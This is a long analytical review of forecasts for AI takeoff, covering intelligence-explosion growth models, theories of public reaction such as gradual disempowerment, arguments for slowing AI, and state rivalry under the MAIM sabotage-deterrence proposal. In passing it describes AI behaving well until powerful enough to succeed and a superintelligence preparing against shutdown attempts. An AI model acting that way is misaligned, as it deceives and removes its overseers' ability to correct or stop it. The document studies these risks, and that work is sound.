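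In the model's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the one before, so improvements in research taste alone do not produce an explosion. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Growth in computing power also speeds progress. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's overall estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

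By Lifland's odds, a response with a stipulated lag of one year would have a 70% chance of arriving before superintelligence, and one with a lag of three years would have a 40% chance. These chances apply if the disruption starts when the automated coder appears, but programmers at ordinary companies would probably have felt the effects sooner. Lifland also sets a fairly low bar for superintelligence, requiring the AI to exceed the best human by twice the margin by which the best human exceeds the median professional. The interval would be longer under Google DeepMind's much stricter definition.

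These forecasts are sensitive to modelling choices as well as data. An earlier version of the model did not properly allow for research getting harder. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much early systems speed up research pushed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder about two years later. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need pushed it another year later.

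METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the newer model for depending too heavily on the time horizon. A single parameter, which sets whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. If today's AI were enough to destabilise society, that change could add 21 years to the interval between disruptive AI and superintelligence.

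Recent evidence makes the later dates harder to believe. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work without close supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. They give mid-2028 as a tentative date for AI that can carry out research projects lasting months. Systems still fail at some things that experienced people can do. GPT-6, for instance, could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks.

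So far, the productivity gains have not been large enough to set off an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably getting close. METR (2026) published a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its researchers co-wrote. METR lists several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It also calls the paper's parameter estimates very loose.

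### Growth in total research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought look at the total amount of thinking that goes into research. They estimate that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

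They describe this as AI effort growing 600 times as fast as human effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. Measured in doublings, the ratio is about 80, because AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort takes almost 18 years to double once.

The important moment in their argument is parity, when AI contributes as much to research as people do. After that, total research effort grows at about the rate of AI effort rather than human effort. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and software does not feed back into its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold. Research effort would double ten times in a little over four years in the conservative scenario and in just over two in the aggressive one. A response that took three years would be ready before the tenth doubling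 only in the conservative scenario. These are not forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, because research effort is not the same as ability.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, by multiplying three trends. Each year, chips improve about 1.5-fold for the same money, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, or a thousandfold in three years. They don't model the feedback loop, so this growth assumes no help from automated research. They don't know how much it would improve AI's abilities, because returns could diminish so sharply that exponential growth in effective compute brings only linear gains.

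The same trends also affect when the interval begins, because an existing AI ability may become destabilising once it is cheap enough. The computing cost of running a given AI workload falls by an estimated factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. If only a government can now afford enough AI to search every power company's software for flaws, a student could afford it within a decade, even if the best systems never improved.

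Some models extend the loop beyond AI companies. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how abundant machine intelligence could speed up technological progress in general and the production of goods, if businesses used it throughout the economy. In related research, they derived the conditions under which research and output would grow without limit in finite time. Chan and colleagues summarise one result: fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. These conditions do not show when an explosion would happen. But a loop that runs through chip factories would be slower and much more visible than one that runs only through software, which would make a response before superintelligence more likely.

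### Whether growth could last

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest objection. An intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating over many generations of AI, and he argues that its proponents haven't produced strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources run short. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Growth is hyperbolic if its rate keeps rising so steeply that the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. They note that real-world obstacles normally bend such curves into an S shape long before then.

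Ord answers that a hyperbolic model can be useful even if it fits for only a short time, because it might still cover a very large range of abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, which seems to leave room for almost 17 doublings before AI learns as efficiently as people. Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against a literal singularity than against ten quick doublings, and ten may be enough. However, nobody has tested the equation at such speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year.

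The most familiar part of the objection is that research gets harder. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The models include this effect, which β measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, so r is only about 0.3, and automated research across the economy would slow down unless computing power kept growing. The case for an explosion depends on software being much easier to improve than technology in general.

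Estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew very quickly during the years they cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software progress may have been possible only because of that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. It is hard to say which error is larger.

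The need for experiments may limit progress more than the supply of ideas. Researchers have to test new methods, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Efficiency gains don't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, so experiments take up as large a share of the chips as before. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might get better at this. Tadepalli's model omits this constraint, because it includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers. His 49% figure would presumably be lower if experiments were a serious constraint.

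Computing power limits the automated workforce less severely. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost as much to run as today's. Their 17-month calculation starts from the current pace of progress and does not include a sudden jump from thousands to millions. After such a jump, the first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months if there were enough computing power for experiments.

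### The time each generation takes

Ord objects instead that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a system before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

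In an old thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three. At that pace, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computers become infinitely fast. But if no doubling can take less than a month, only six fit into the same period, and computers end up 64 times as fast.

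Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more. If each run takes at least three months and yields at most one doubling, the ten doublings that took 18 months on Chan and colleagues' inputs would take about 32 months. A company might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of retraining from scratch. When Lifland and his co-forecasters added retraining time to their model in 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

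A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee more warning, though, because each generation could bring a larger jump. Ord shows that progress can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, and he regards this as the default for feedback loops of this kind. He also warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If each release is ten times as capable as the last, there may be no system harmful enough to alarm people but weak enough for them to stop.

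### What the models hold fixed

None of these equations has a variable for war, regulation or unrest. Tadepalli reasonably holds chips and human researchers constant because neither could grow much during a quick explosion, but his model doesn't allow for a government taking chips away. Genewein and colleagues explicitly leave legal and regulatory constraints out of their growth forecasts, although they later discuss deliberate slowdown as a possible obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse slow the growth of computing power in some scenarios to account for electricity shortages, not voter opposition to data centres.

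The AI Futures model comes closest to including a pullback by investors. It allows growth in computing power and staff to slow as companies reach limits on investment, energy and chip production. But the forecasters set that slowdown in advance, so a stock market crash caused by AI in one simulated year does not reduce spending in the next. Lifland and his colleagues have since clarified that their dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down.

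Forecasting on the assumption that society does nothing is a sensible way to study technology. But using the resulting dates to show that society cannot affect the path is circular.

A response to the disruption is easy to add to a toy model. In the first row of the table, superintelligence arrives 70 months after AI disrupts society. In this example, λ is 1, β is 0.8, and a government shuts down half the chips used for automated research three years after the disruption. This halves R at every level of software, so progress is half as fast and the remaining 34 months become 67. Superintelligence then arrives after about 103 months. If the government acts after one year instead, it arrives after about 127 months.

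The same calculation applies to responses that speed up progress. If the disruption is a cyberattack, and the government doubles the chips after three years because it fears a rival, superintelligence arrives after about 53 months. A growth model can show how much a given response matters at a given time, but it cannot predict which response a frightened government would choose.

Investors could slow AI progress substantially even without new laws. In Genewein and colleagues' accounting, growth in spending multiplies effective compute by 2.5 each year. If a political crisis led investors to keep spending flat, better chips and algorithms would still increase effective compute about fourfold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take five years instead of three.

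## Theories of public reaction: gradual decline or organised conflict

Social theorists and philosophers disagree about how workers, voters and governments will react as AI takes over more of their work. Some expect AI to harm people gradually, with no effective resistance. Others expect people to notice, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before superintelligence arrives.

### Gradual disempowerment

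In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how human influence could decline without effective resistance. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Elections and consumer choice help, but so does a government's need for taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions can carry on without most people and have less reason to give them what they want, even if no AI system rebels.

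In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Workers spend their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what households want. If companies replace workers with AI, that money no longer goes to workers. A company that keeps its human staff risks losing to competitors that don't. Young people also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, so employers find fewer skilled applicants and automate sooner.

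People might welcome the early stages of automation. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and collapse later, but still before automation is complete. People could also stay rich through stocks or welfare payments while their share of economic power shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Few people join a revolt while their pay is rising, so opposition may be weakest in these early stages, when it has the best chance of success.

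Culture also loses a safeguard, because AI can write and spread ideas without human followers. In the past, an ideology needed living followers, and communities that it ruined tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage it could do. People learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they learned to recognise spam, but AI may produce them faster than people can learn. Many people will also welcome AI companions, tutors and therapists, which offer more patience than most humans can.

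The paper compares governments to countries that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and whose citizens take less part in politics. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also stop relying on human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and use AI surveillance to break up protests before they grow.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to rely for their living on a state that no longer needs them.

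In this account, politics and the economy could change radically without slowing the companies that build AI, and competition to adopt their products would help pay for the next system. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, disruption may well not slow the development of superintelligence, however long that takes.

### Accumulating crises

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk is that a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe. Accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

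Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow and regional conflicts grow into wars. Governments can't organise a joint response because each is struggling with its own crisis.

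Many people in this scenario are angry, but earlier damage has left them unable to act together. They don't trust the same information, and those who fear surveillance keep quiet. When citizens do resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it.

The disaster in this scenario doesn't require superintelligence. If it came first, it would probably prevent anyone from building superintelligence for a long time, because data centres need electricity and chip factories need international trade. In Chalmers's terms, the collapse would be a situational defeater.

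Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines a related danger in which harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment interact and do more damage together than they would separately. He explicitly assumes that change will be slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. He doesn't argue that this is likely, and accepts that it may hold only briefly. If superintelligence followed full automation of AI research within 18 months, as the faster growth estimates imply, the harms would need to have built up for years beforehand.

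### How people might change AI's course

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group reduce people to onlookers. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. He then describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of AI.

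People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as depositors who believe a false rumour of bankruptcy can bankrupt a bank by withdrawing their money. Jedlička points out that the real cause of layoffs matters less than what the public blames for them. If executives blame AI for cuts they made because of their own mistakes, a backlash could begin before AI has taken many jobs, which would shorten the response lag. The lag could lengthen if people blamed foreign competition for jobs that AI had taken.

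Beliefs have much more effect once people organise around them. Organisers need a shared story about who is responsible, as well as money, staff and a political opening. Jedlička's main example is Marxism, which began as an analysis of industrial society and became the basis for mass movements both for and against it. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, opposed by a bloc of people who have lost their jobs or independence to AI. Many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, so they may be better placed to organise than the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines. But the loyalists would have more money, and their numbers would grow with the industry. Conflict between the two blocs could therefore either speed up or slow down AI development.

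Some early choices, such as the width of Britain's railway tracks, are hard to reverse because so much comes to depend on them. Jedlička expects similar lock-in from decisions about how companies train AI and whether they publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The timing of protests may therefore matter as much as their size. A government that forbids a company to publish its next model still can't recall the copies of the last one. Lock-in also limits Jedlička's case, because it makes AI's path harder to change each year.

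Political systems would handle this disruption differently. The European Union has binding AI rules and strong protection for workers, the United States has relied more on voluntary measures, and China's Communist Party has strong control over both the economy and public debate. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in these places and thinks Europe may absorb job losses with less social tension. Reactions in the United States and China matter most for superintelligence because the leading developers are there. Even a general strike that transformed French labour law might barely affect a company in California.

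Jedlička's last two mechanisms are psychological. The first is attachment. People become attached to those who reliably comfort them, and he cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak but offered touch and warmth. The second is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. An AI assistant that monitors or nags its user could provoke it, so the same product might create both committed defenders and committed opponents of AI. However, a child's bond with a robot is very different from an adult's vote on AI policy, and Jedlička only sketches the steps between them.

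### The social singularity

In most accounts of a technological singularity, social upheaval follows the breakthrough or arrives with it. Jedlička thinks the upheaval could come first. He defines a social singularity as a break in social life caused by the expectation that superintelligence is approaching. The reaction must be strong enough, and institutions must act on it enough, to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests or slow regulation alone don't qualify.

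Suppose most US senators become convinced in 2028 that superintelligence is two years away. AI has caused no disaster or mass unemployment, but Congress puts the leading companies under military control. If the generals halt the research, the forecast will have prevented what it predicted, but if they greatly increase its funding and superintelligence arrives in 2029, the forecast will have helped to bring it about sooner than predicted.

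The timing test would miss a case like this because the response comes before any destabilisation. Existing AI still contributes to the response, because senators who had never seen an impressive system would be unlikely to believe the forecast.

Jedlička does not claim that a social singularity would stop superintelligence. He allows that people might ignore the warnings, or that a government might crush an uprising and emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades. He even accepts that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. All of these outcomes are possible, but because his theory allows for all of them, it rules out very little and is more useful for adding scenarios to a forecaster's list than for choosing between them.

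### Do the gradual accounts leave out resistance?

Jedlička's most specific criticism is that the two gradual accounts include only positive feedback, in which each change produces more of the same. Negative feedback works against a change, as when layoffs provoke a strike that saves the remaining jobs.

The charge is wrong if taken literally. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". They discuss several forms of resistance and explain why each might weaken. The table's last column, on when each form would still work, is an inference from their reasoning.

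| Form of resistance | Why it might weaken | When it would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers can use AI instead | Until AI can do the strikers' jobs |
| Boycotts | People control less of total spending | While most spending comes from households |
| Revolt | AI helps the state predict and prevent it | While the state needs human police and soldiers |
| Redistribution | People become dependent on the state | While the state still needs their work and taxes |
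| Legal limits on AI | Companies evade them and other countries profit by refusing them | If the major powers adopt and enforce them together |

Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about the end of the process than about the beginning. The people who run power stations, data centres and chip factories could do a lot to delay AI development until machines can replace them. Whether they would try depends on how angry they become before then. Rising wages would make an attempt less likely, and sudden mass layoffs more likely.

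The charge is fairer as a complaint about emphasis. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't describe unions or parties growing, winning elections and changing the rules, and its brief discussion of revolt is mostly about how AI could prevent one. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, conditions only get worse, although her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries and she mentions in a note that negative feedback can contain an escalating process up to some threshold.

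Bales leaves out cases in which AI strengthens defences more than attacks. He compares this to how engineers study the ways a space mission could fail without spending equal time on how it might succeed. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it means his scenarios provide little evidence of how likely resistance is to fail.

### Deliberate slowdown

Genewein and colleagues think that misuse by rogue actors, or military or political abuse of AI, could lead to a deliberate slowdown, as could accidents and public backlash. They cite research in which people strongly supported regulation even when the researchers presented it as slowing AI's benefits. They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that serious failures should be expected in complex, tightly connected systems. Such failures often begin with managers' decisions rather than a faulty part, so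 fixing the software may not be enough to restore trust in a company.

Genewein and colleagues also describe pressures against slowing AI development. A slowdown could delay advances in medicine and reduce economic growth, which might itself destabilise society. A country that slows down alone may weaken its economy and its army, and no global authority can make other countries slow down too.

The most general of these pressures is "military–economic adaptationism". States and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. After enough competition, most survivors will be adopters, whatever their citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same research, so their case for gradual disempowerment partly rests on the same premise as the case against a lasting slowdown.

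That premise is more convincing over fifty years than over five. A country that paused its largest training runs for two years would probably survive, and the delay alone would change the path to superintelligence. In the short run, the fear of falling behind matters more than actually falling behind. That fear depends on how leaders interpret their rivals' progress, so it can grow or fade much faster than military power.

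Genewein and colleagues don't estimate how likely a slowdown is or how long it would last. They leave its importance as an open research question.

A slowdown also has to come before superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that people will have several checkpoints at which to intervene. It finds the checkpoints after superintelligence unpromising, since a superintelligent system could obtain resources without human help and prepare for attempts to shut it down. Earlier checkpoints include pauses like the six-month one that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, called for in 2023.

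### Accidents and bans

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes ways humanity might survive the development of AI. In one, the "cultural plateau", people ban research that would make AI more powerful. Cappelen and his co-authors look for a ban that could last thousands of years. It might cover only systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even programming languages.

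They identify three obstacles. People would have to agree that AI threatens their existence, many of them would gain by continuing to build it, and nobody in a race wants to be the only one to stop. A bad accident could help with the first obstacle by making the danger visible, but it would help less with the other two. A ban that collapsed after ten years would fail by their standard but would still delay superintelligence.

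If accidents help to bring about a ban, preventing them could be a mistake. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, attribute this argument to Cappelen and his co-authors and assess it. In outline, it runs:

1. People are unlikely to support a ban unless they see AI do serious harm.
2. Safety work makes accidents rarer and less severe.
3. So safety work makes a ban less likely.
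4. If humanity needs a ban to survive, safety work may increase the risk of catastrophe.

The proposed alternative is to allow accidents to happen and use them to win support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never pass and may not be necessary. They also doubt that this strategy would work. Companies can describe the problem behind a small accident as a glitch and fix it, while after an enormous accident it may be too late to act. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed.

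To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each serious accident has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and a ban removes a 30% risk of catastrophe. Twenty accidents give a 33% chance of a ban and reduce the overall risk to about 20%. With only ten accidents, the chance of a ban is 18% and the risk is about 25%. Preventing ten of them therefore does more harm than good if it changes nothing else. But if the same work also cuts the risk without a ban from 30% to 24% or less, its benefits outweigh the harm, even before counting the people those ten accidents would have hurt.

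The 2% would also vary with the size of the accident. A minor failure probably has almost no chance of leading to a worldwide ban, so preventing it loses little useful warning and may teach engineers how to prevent a worse one. The argument for allowing accidents as warnings is more plausible for those that kill many people, but they are also the hardest to justify.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use job losses to build support for a ban. Companies can't dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch, and it could bring unions and small businesses into a campaign that few of them would otherwise join. But they think the losses must come quickly. When jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people who can't find work may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Although they want a mass movement, they too expect gradual harm to meet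 weak resistance.

They acknowledge that in the short run their strategy might involve the unpleasant step of opposing policies that protect workers from automation, so that enough workers become angry. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarians to power or raise international tensions, and either would make a global ban harder to reach. The plan might also fail if workers learned that their would-be allies had wanted them to lose their jobs.

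Even a workers' movement that won a ban on using AI could leave the path to superintelligence unchanged. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that such a ban probably wouldn't stop research, because investors could keep paying for it while they worked to get the ban lifted. If it were lifted, companies might release much more capable systems all at once, causing far greater job losses than a steady rollout would have. To change the path, the movement would have to win limits on research itself.

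The campaign could also come too late, since there are more barriers to using AI throughout the economy than to building a dangerous system. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies need profitable products to keep their investors, so mass automation should come before a dangerous system. This is plausible if companies need the revenue from each generation of AI to fund the next. It is less plausible if investors fund several generations in advance, or if AI can improve itself quickly on chips that a company already owns.

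### What would tell the accounts apart

A few quiet years would be weak evidence for either theory, because Jedlička allows for a long calm before a revolt and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during a decline. The response to a large shock, such as AI eliminating a million office jobs in a single year, would be more informative. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments might offer benefits and retraining, but employers would find ways around any limits on automation and AI research would continue as before. Jedlička's account would gain support if unions or new parties grew around the issue and won lasting limits on AI development.

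Another test is whether resistance becomes more or less effective as automation spreads. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much influence democratic processes still have. If strikes failed more often in heavily automated industries than in similar ones that still relied on people, that would support their account. Both accounts could also be right at different times, if a decade of conflict ended with one side losing and a long decline followed.

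Neither account gives the thresholds that a forecast would need. Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage a society can take before it cannot recover, and the time axis of her diagram has no units. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for human influence as a question for research. Jedlička thinks his mechanisms could take years or decades, and leaves others to work out when each would be decisive. These gaps make it impossible to compare the response lag with the interval.

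The accounts also give no estimate of how much a protest of a given size would delay AI development, or of how the delay would depend on who takes part. A strike by a few thousand technicians at the factories that make the most advanced chips might cause a longer delay than a march by a million office workers.

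## Rivalry between states: strategic theory and war games

A government facing strikes or angry voters also has to think about its rivals. If it believes another state is close to superintelligence, it may speed up its own programme whatever its voters want, which would bring superintelligence closer. Or it may try to sabotage the other state's programme, which could delay superintelligence but might also start a war.

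### Fear of falling behind

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, one of Genewein's co-authors, named military–economic adaptationism in 2015. In this theory, states that adopt a powerful technology conquer the others, outcompete them or push them into copying, but only where competition is strong enough. Japan's rulers, for example, shut out most foreign trade for over two centuries, until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Their successors industrialised the country within a few decades.

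Fear of losing such a competition can make leaders reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their own system. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

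The worse defeat looks to a leader, the more risk the leader will accept. Suppose a leader scores winning the race at 100 and losing control of AI at 0, and is sure that the rival will win if the leader holds back. A leader who scores the rival's victory at 90 should race only if the risk of losing control is below 10%, while one who scores it at 20 should accept any risk below 80%. If three states each take a 10% risk independently, the chance that at least one loses control is 27%.

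Weaker AI could create this fear well before superintelligence is close. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that AI might make possible, including a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure and sensors that locate hidden nuclear submarines. Either might be possible without superintelligence. A state that could no longer hide its submarines might put far more money into AI, or attack while it still could.

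In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons, which produces a classic arms race. He also expects major powers to respond if an adversary is developing something that could give it a decisive advantage.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the American research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in the dominant outcome each sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons, the option of striking first and repeated play all make the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is more surprising, because repetition often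 helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between states. A state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it controlled the system or lost control of it, so the rivals would have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded. If every leading state expects such sabotage, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attack, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

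The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run or make its rival's chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

States can deter a rival in these ways only if they can see what it is building. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a state spy on most AI companies. They also favour inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a data centre and report only whether it complies with an agreement.

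States also need the means to do serious damage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could sabotage the site before it is finished.

For the threat to be believable, each side must know that the other is ready to attack and roughly what would provoke an attack. The main trigger Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves.

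Finally, the attacks have to stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences in 1972.

If MAIM works, it will probably delay superintelligence. Its proposers expect a stalemate while states work out how to verify an agreement, and they don't intend the stalemate to last for decades. A government could respond very quickly if it had a cyberattack ready. Preparing one takes longer, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they would need.

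### A worked example

In a simple version of the game, with invented payoffs, the leading state decides whether to race for superintelligence, and its rival then decides whether to sabotage the project.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 5 | 5 |
| Leader races, rival does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Leader races, sabotage succeeds | 2 | 3 |
| Leader races, sabotage fails | 10 | −1 |

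If sabotage always succeeds, the rival will respond to a race by attacking, because its payoff is 3 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. The leader can foresee this and holds back, because its payoff is 5 if it holds back and 2 if it races and is attacked. Neither attacks, and superintelligence is delayed.

Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability s. Attacking gives the rival an average of 3s − (1 − s), or 4s − 1, so it attacks if s is above 25%. Racing gives the leader an average of 2s + 10(1 − s), or 10 − 8s, which is less than 5 only if s is above 62.5%. If s is between those two figures, the leader races and the rival attacks, so moderately effective sabotage leads to conflict without deterring the leader.

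Poor detection weakens deterrence in the same way as poor weapons. If the rival has an 80% chance of detecting the race in time and a 75% chance of stopping it once detected, its overall chance of stopping the race is only 60%, so the leader races.

The risk of escalation can also undermine the threat of sabotage. Suppose every attack carries a 10% chance of a war in which each side loses 20 points, an average loss of 2 points per attack. The rival now attacks only if s, the chance that sabotage works, is above 75%. If s is 70%, the leader would have held back without the risk of war, but with it the rival no longer attacks and the leader races unopposed.

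### Objections and replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluate MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and a colleague quote their objection that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, since both end up without one. If so, the leader's payoff for holding back in the example would fall from 5 to 2, and it would do no worse by racing than by holding back, even if sabotage were certain.

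Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This seems right, and even a one-year delay would change the path to superintelligence, though slowing a race achieves much less than a stable peace would.

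Critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth at least about 122 when π is 90%, or 9,100 when π is 10%. Missiles that can survive an attack lower π, which makes striking first a very bad bet. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent deterrent, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and have no retaliation to fear.

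Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need a second strike because it relies on pre-emption. A state acts before its rival wins, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. However, this works only if the state notices the danger in time.

States may find it hard to tell when a rival's AI development warrants sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a state could approach fully automated research in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

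Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can also deter rivals. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. States can start with what they learn from spying, and use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. The 18 months calculated from Chan and colleagues' estimates would leave time for spying and warnings, but a few weeks might not.

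Sabotage may not stop a project. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Supply chains may be a better target, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

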